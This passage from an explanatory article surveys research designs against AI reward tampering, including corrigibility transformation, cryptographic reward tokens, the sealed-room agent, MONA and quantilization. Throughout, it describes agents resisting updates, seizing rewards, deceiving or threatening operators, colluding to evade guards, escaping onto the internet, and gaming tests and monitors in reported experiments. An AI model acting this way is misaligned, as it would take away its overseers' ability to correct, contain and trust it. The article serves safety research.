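Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between change-aware and change-blind agents open, because it depends on whether accidental damage or resistance to correction is the greater danger. Accepting correction seems more important while an agent is new, because its designers have probably made mistakes in its reward function and can keep intruders out by other means.

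Everitt and colleagues suggest a combined design that might reduce the conflict. The agent would learn about its goal in an uninfluenceable way but be change-blind about the learning process itself. It could plan for what the user might say tomorrow, and it would have no reason to stop the designers from replacing a faulty learning process.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert an existing goal into one that accepts updates. The agent values each action as if it could refuse any update without losing reward, and gets a small bonus for accepting. The can-collecting robot's discounted reward would fall from 5 to 1 if it let its designers update it. If blocking the update reduces its reward by 0.5, an ordinary realistic robot compares 4.5 with 1 and blocks it. After the conversion, the robot values continuing to work at 5, as if it had refused the update, and blocking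 at 4.5. A bonus of 0.1 raises the value of working and accepting the update to 5.1, so it accepts. It would presumably accept an intruder's update too, so the designers would still have to control who could send one.

It is unclear whether any developer had applied one of these designs to a large system by 2026. Uesato and colleagues' neural networks in a simulated room are much closer to practice than the grids and the 20-situation model, but still far from a leading language model. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues said an important next step was to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

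Researchers have at least trained language models in similar grids. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that were trained on the visible reward, using ordinary reinforcement learning and none of these designs. The visible reward rose, but the hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

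## Does it help to guard the reward or shorten the agent's planning?

Developers who can't build an agent with no reason to tamper with its reward can still try to make tampering fail or go unrewarded. They might secure the reward against interference, hide how it reaches the agent, or train the agent so that long schemes never earn it any reward. An agent that has learned to want reward will mostly still want it under these measures, so they tend to work only while its abilities stay below some level.

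### A reward module that learning can't change

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design for intelligent machines in which part of the reward is fixed. The agent predicts the results of its possible actions, and a cost module scores those predictions, with a low cost equivalent to a high reward. The module combines a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which learning can't alter, with a trainable critic that learns to predict later intrinsic costs.

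Hard-wiring the reward module would stop an agent from exploiting a bug like the one that let the chess agent replace its utility function, but the agent could still defeat it by controlling what the module senses or replacing the hardware. If engineers burned the can-collecting robot's reward program into a chip, the robot could still lean on its scale. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 beat its detector in a similar way, without changing the scoring program.

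The module might also be wrong from the start, and hard-wiring the reward doesn't help with anything developers need to do to repair it. According to *MONA*, the DeepMind paper that includes the Camera Dropbox world, they have to notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and switch the agent off and replace it, all before the agent causes serious harm.

Developers could also set other AI systems to guard the reward. Michael Cohen argued in an interview with Hear This Idea that this fails if the guards want reward too. A very advanced agent could offer to build a helper that secures maximum reward for all of them forever, and the guards would only have to keep quiet. When an interviewer suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting another, Cohen compared this to two people throwing basketballs from opposite sides and hoping the balls always collide above the basket.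 His objection applies to guards that plan for their own long-term reward, but not necessarily to simpler guards, such as an alarm.

### Tokens that the agent can't forge

In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Reward button alignment*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested making the reward something an agent can't manufacture. Before building the AI, its designers would generate secret numbers that serve as cipher keys, then build the ciphers into its motivation system so that it valued receiving the keys. Its operators would hand over these "cryptographic reward tokens" at a steady rate while it cooperated and destroy the rest if it tried to seize them.

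Bostrom wanted each token to matter far more than all the later ones together. The first would give the AI 99 per cent of its maximum possible utility, the second 99 per cent of what remained, and so on. He supposed that the AI would run at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token if it rebelled, and less than a 1 per cent risk if it cooperated.

Suppose the available utility totals 1, with 0.99 coming from the next token and 0.01 from all later ones, and losing one token ends the supply. If the AI cooperates at a 1 per cent risk per token, it can expect about 0.99. If it rebels at a 2 per cent risk, and success guarantees every later token, it can expect 0.98. Cooperating is slightly better, and would still be better if the next token were worth only half of the available utility.

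The steep decline in value is essential. If every token were worth the same and the AI had a discount factor of 0.999, cooperating for ever at a 1 per cent risk per token would be worth about 90 tokens, while a rebellion with a 98 per cent chance of permanent control would be worth about 980.

Bostrom thought the scheme could fail in several ways. The AI might not trust its operators, who could change their minds, demand more, fail to notice that it had done its part, or become incapacitated. If these dangers raised the risk of cooperating to 5 per cent while rebelling still risked only 2 per cent, the same calculation would favour rebellion. The scheme also assumes that the operators can tell whether the AI's work serves their interests. And he thought an AI already loose in the world might very easily take the rewards from the humans guarding them.

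Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to "give" an AI a chosen final goal, as Bostrom's version requires. Programmers could instead train an agent to want the tokens, as they would train it to want button presses. Byrnes thinks tokens would be only slightly better than a button, perhaps if several people had to agree to release each one. An agent could defeat the tokens by getting the keys before anyone destroyed them, or by manipulating the people who release the tokens. If it had learned to want the reward that follows a valid token, it could also attack the program that checks the numbers.

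A weak guard might still delay the agent. Byrnes considers asking a guarded agent to devise a better way of aligning AI and rewarding it with a button press. The agent might produce a plan that convinces people but doesn't work, or it might find seizing the button easier. A second copy of the agent could argue against the first one's plan, but both copies would gain by cooperating to take over the buttons. Byrnes doesn't think the idea is crazy, but he expects subverting the arrangement to be easier than solving the problem and explaining the solution to a human.

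### Hiding how the reward arrives

Programmers might do better if the agent had no button or token to want. Byrnes's email arrangement, in which the reward arrives without any visible sign, is one way to do this. A reader of *Reward button alignment* found it promising because the agent might already value its work before it discovered the reward's source. The reader also saw a risk, comparing the agent to students punished for cheating, some of whom learn that cheating is wrong while others learn to cheat only when the teacher is out of the room.

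Byrnes expects the agent to learn something like the second lesson, because programmers can reward only what they observe. Suppose an agent has sent 100 emails: 90 were good and looked good, 5 were good but looked bad, and 5 were bad but looked good. The programmers give a reward of 1 to every email that looks good and 0 to the others. Suppose also that the critic starts by predicting a reward of 0.5 for being good plus 0.5 for looking good. It predicts the 90 ordinary cases perfectly, so they don't change it. A bad email that looks good gets 1 instead of the predicted 0.5, which raises the value the critic assigns to looking good. A good email that looks bad gets 0 instead of 0.5, which lowers the value it assigns to being good. After enough such cases, the critic assigns value only to looking good.

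This can happen only if the critic can distinguish the two, so hiding the reward works less well as the agent learns what its programmers overlook. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. He thinks such rewards have this weakness whether or not the agent can see them arrive. He expects the agent to try to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power by any means and help the original with whatever it wants.

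The argument is convincing about what the critic would learn but less so about the result. An agent could care about how its emails look without wanting power over anyone. Byrnes says that he made no strong argument about the agent's goals, and that they would depend on the details of its training.

### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes would prefer a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. Two people may give the same present, one out of kindness and the other to win a favour, and a reward based only on behaviour would be the same for both. He believes the human brain can tell such cases apart because simple circuits learn to recognise certain kinds of thought, such as thoughts about another person's feelings, and send signals about them to the brain's reward function. People could then find it rewarding to be kind, and not only to be seen being kind.

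An artificial version might use a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity. Some agents already get a curiosity reward, which depends on what they failed to predict as well as on what happened. But nobody has shown how to do the same for honesty or kindness. Programmers would need reliable examples of the right thoughts to train the classifier, and the meaning of a pattern of activity could change as the agent learned more. Training would also reward any thoughts the classifier mistakenly labeled as right, so the agent could drift towards those.

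Reading an agent's thoughts doesn't by itself change what it wants. Byrnes points out that if programmers looked inside a button-loving agent and found it planning to escape, they would only confirm what they expected. An agent could defeat a thought-based reward if it could work out which thoughts score well and keep its real plans in a form the classifier misses.

### A locked room and a short horizon

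Another approach is to let the agent seek reward only over the near future. In the earlier example, honest work earned 1 point at every tenth step, while seizing control earned 1 point at every step from step 20 onwards. Suppose the agent counts only the points in its current episode and is sure that seizure would succeed. In a 20-step episode, honest work earns 2 points and seizure earns 1, but in a 30-step episode, honest work earns 3 and seizure earns 11.

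*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short planning horizon with physical isolation. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step brings a reward of 0. The agent maximizes reward only within the current episode, so it gains no reward from plans that depend on something happening outside the room. It can still learn from all its earlier episodes.

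But the rewards end up in a computer's memory, and the agent might suppose that its reward is whatever number the memory finally holds. As with the box and the camera, ordinary experience can't rule this theory out. An agent that believed it might trick the operator into arranging for that number to change after the door opens.

Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent give less weight to theories that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a theory's starting weight by β, a number below 1. With β = 0.5, 20 extra cells reduce that weight to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be. Cohen and colleagues assume that tracking the agent's effects on the outside world during an episode takes more memory than treating that world as frozen until the door opens. On that assumption, they prove that if β is small enough,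 the agent will eventually have no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers want. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

They have only informal arguments about what happens before then. The best one is that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of theories. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still calls the design "not practical".

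The agent could also deceive the operator, since a convincing wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one. Cohen and colleagues think this is tolerable because people could discover the mistake afterwards and try again, for instance by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. The agent might instead threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

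The arrangement would fail against an agent that could affect the outside world during an episode or stop the episode from ending. Cohen told Hear This Idea that designers should therefore ask how quickly an agent could disable the clock, and not only how quickly it could take over the world. Even if the room contained the agent, people would benefit only from ideas that the operator could understand and take outside. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter also raise the possibility of a legal ban on agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people.

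### Approval in place of foresight

*MONA* applies a short horizon to systems that already exist. Its name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary training adds the value of the next situation, γV(s'), to the reward for each action. MONA drops that term and uses an overseer's forecast instead, so the agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. An action that sets up a later trick gets no credit when the trick succeeds, and earns approval only if the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea.

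The DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Trivial tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem | More varied tests, and code that did better on hidden tests |
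| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | Summaries that hinted at nationality through their tone | Neutral summaries, and decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

One problem in the programming task was to sort a list of numbers. The ordinarily trained model repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged.

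For the loan task, the researchers invented data in which an applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than this, although a monitor read every summary and almost never found a mention of nationality. That model wrote more doubtfully about English applicants, for whom the right decision was always rejection, than about otherwise identical Welsh ones. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model did much worse and the MONA model did about the same.

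Both methods used the same rewards in these comparisons, which is good evidence that the planning horizon caused the difference in results. In the camera world, an agent that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so after training with MONA. But the tests were small, with only two steps in each language task, and the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

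The approval also has to be a real forecast. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the agent went back to hinting at nationality. Better forecasters could cause the same problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might spot the hint and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve of the hint without understanding it.

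MONA agents can outperform their overseers to some extent. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the next situation, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent gives up useful long-range plans along with harmful ones. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. An overseer would have given that move little approval, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it.

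Because of this drawback, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when people could probably still detect and correct cheating. That advice looks weaker after 2026, when OpenAI was slow to discover its models' misbehaviour.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that looked up the expected answer to each test. It could also earn reward by persuading its overseer that a bad action was good. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge, and a more capable agent can do more harm in one step.

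Training an agent with short-term rewards also doesn't guarantee it will have only short-term goals. *Non-myopia stories* describes six ways a model could come to pursue long-term goals. For example, a model that simulates people might adopt their long-term aims. MONA wouldn't reward such a model for a long scheme, but it wouldn't stop the model from attempting one. Still, a reader of *Reward button alignment* thought that deliberately training AI systems to seek reward within a single episode might be safer for a while, because it could make them less likely to scheme for long-term goals.

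### Imitation, quantilization and pessimism

In their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues also raise concerns about imitation learning, quantilization and risk aversion, which Cohen discussed in his interview with Hear This Idea.

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and then does it. Cohen would rather people stuck to imitation learning than tried any of his own proposals. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an agent that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. One of the six objections they answer is that the part of the imitator that decides what to think about might seek power to make better predictions. They reply that its choices would never have had a visible effect outside the computer's calculation, so it would have no reason to think they could.

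A perfect imitator is no more capable than the people it copies. *Open Problems with Myopia* also warns that an imperfect imitator could be unsafe. An imitator that planned ahead might give someone a simple plan because that would make the person easier to imitate. Imitation would fail as a method if some part of the imitator acquired its own goals and understood how to affect the outside world.

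Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, a compromise between imitating people and maximising reward. The agent chooses only from the best of the plans a person might follow, such as the top thousandth by expected reward. With that cutoff, the agent is at most 1,000 times as likely as a person to choose any given plan. If a person would try to seize the reward once in a billion attempts, the agent would try at most once in a million.

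Cohen is concerned that the agent has to estimate what a person might do. In an unfamiliar situation, it might give a one-in-a-million chance to a plan that no person would ever try. If it then chooses only from the top trillionth, it can pick that plan as freely as anything a person would really do, so it is in effect just maximising reward. The protection therefore fails when the agent can find high-reward plans that it wrongly thinks a person might try. Cohen suggests an imitator that gives no probability to actions it is unsure about and asks for another demonstration instead.

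A pessimistic agent considers many theories that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. Suppose it could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of its camera. One theory predicts a reward of 1 for this and another predicts 0, while both predict 0.6 for ordinary work. The agent scores holding up the paper at 0 and work at 0.6, so it keeps working. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it.

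The agent has to be pessimistic enough to take seriously theories that predict bad outcomes, but not so pessimistic that it never does better than its mentor. Cohen said he was having trouble getting a practical version to work. He was more hopeful about RAMBO, a system by other researchers in which one neural network looks for good plans while another looks for plausible ways they could go wrong. But pessimism protects people only while the agent takes seriously some theory in which tampering ends badly for it. If it learned enough to rule out all such theories, it could tamper while remaining just as pessimistic.
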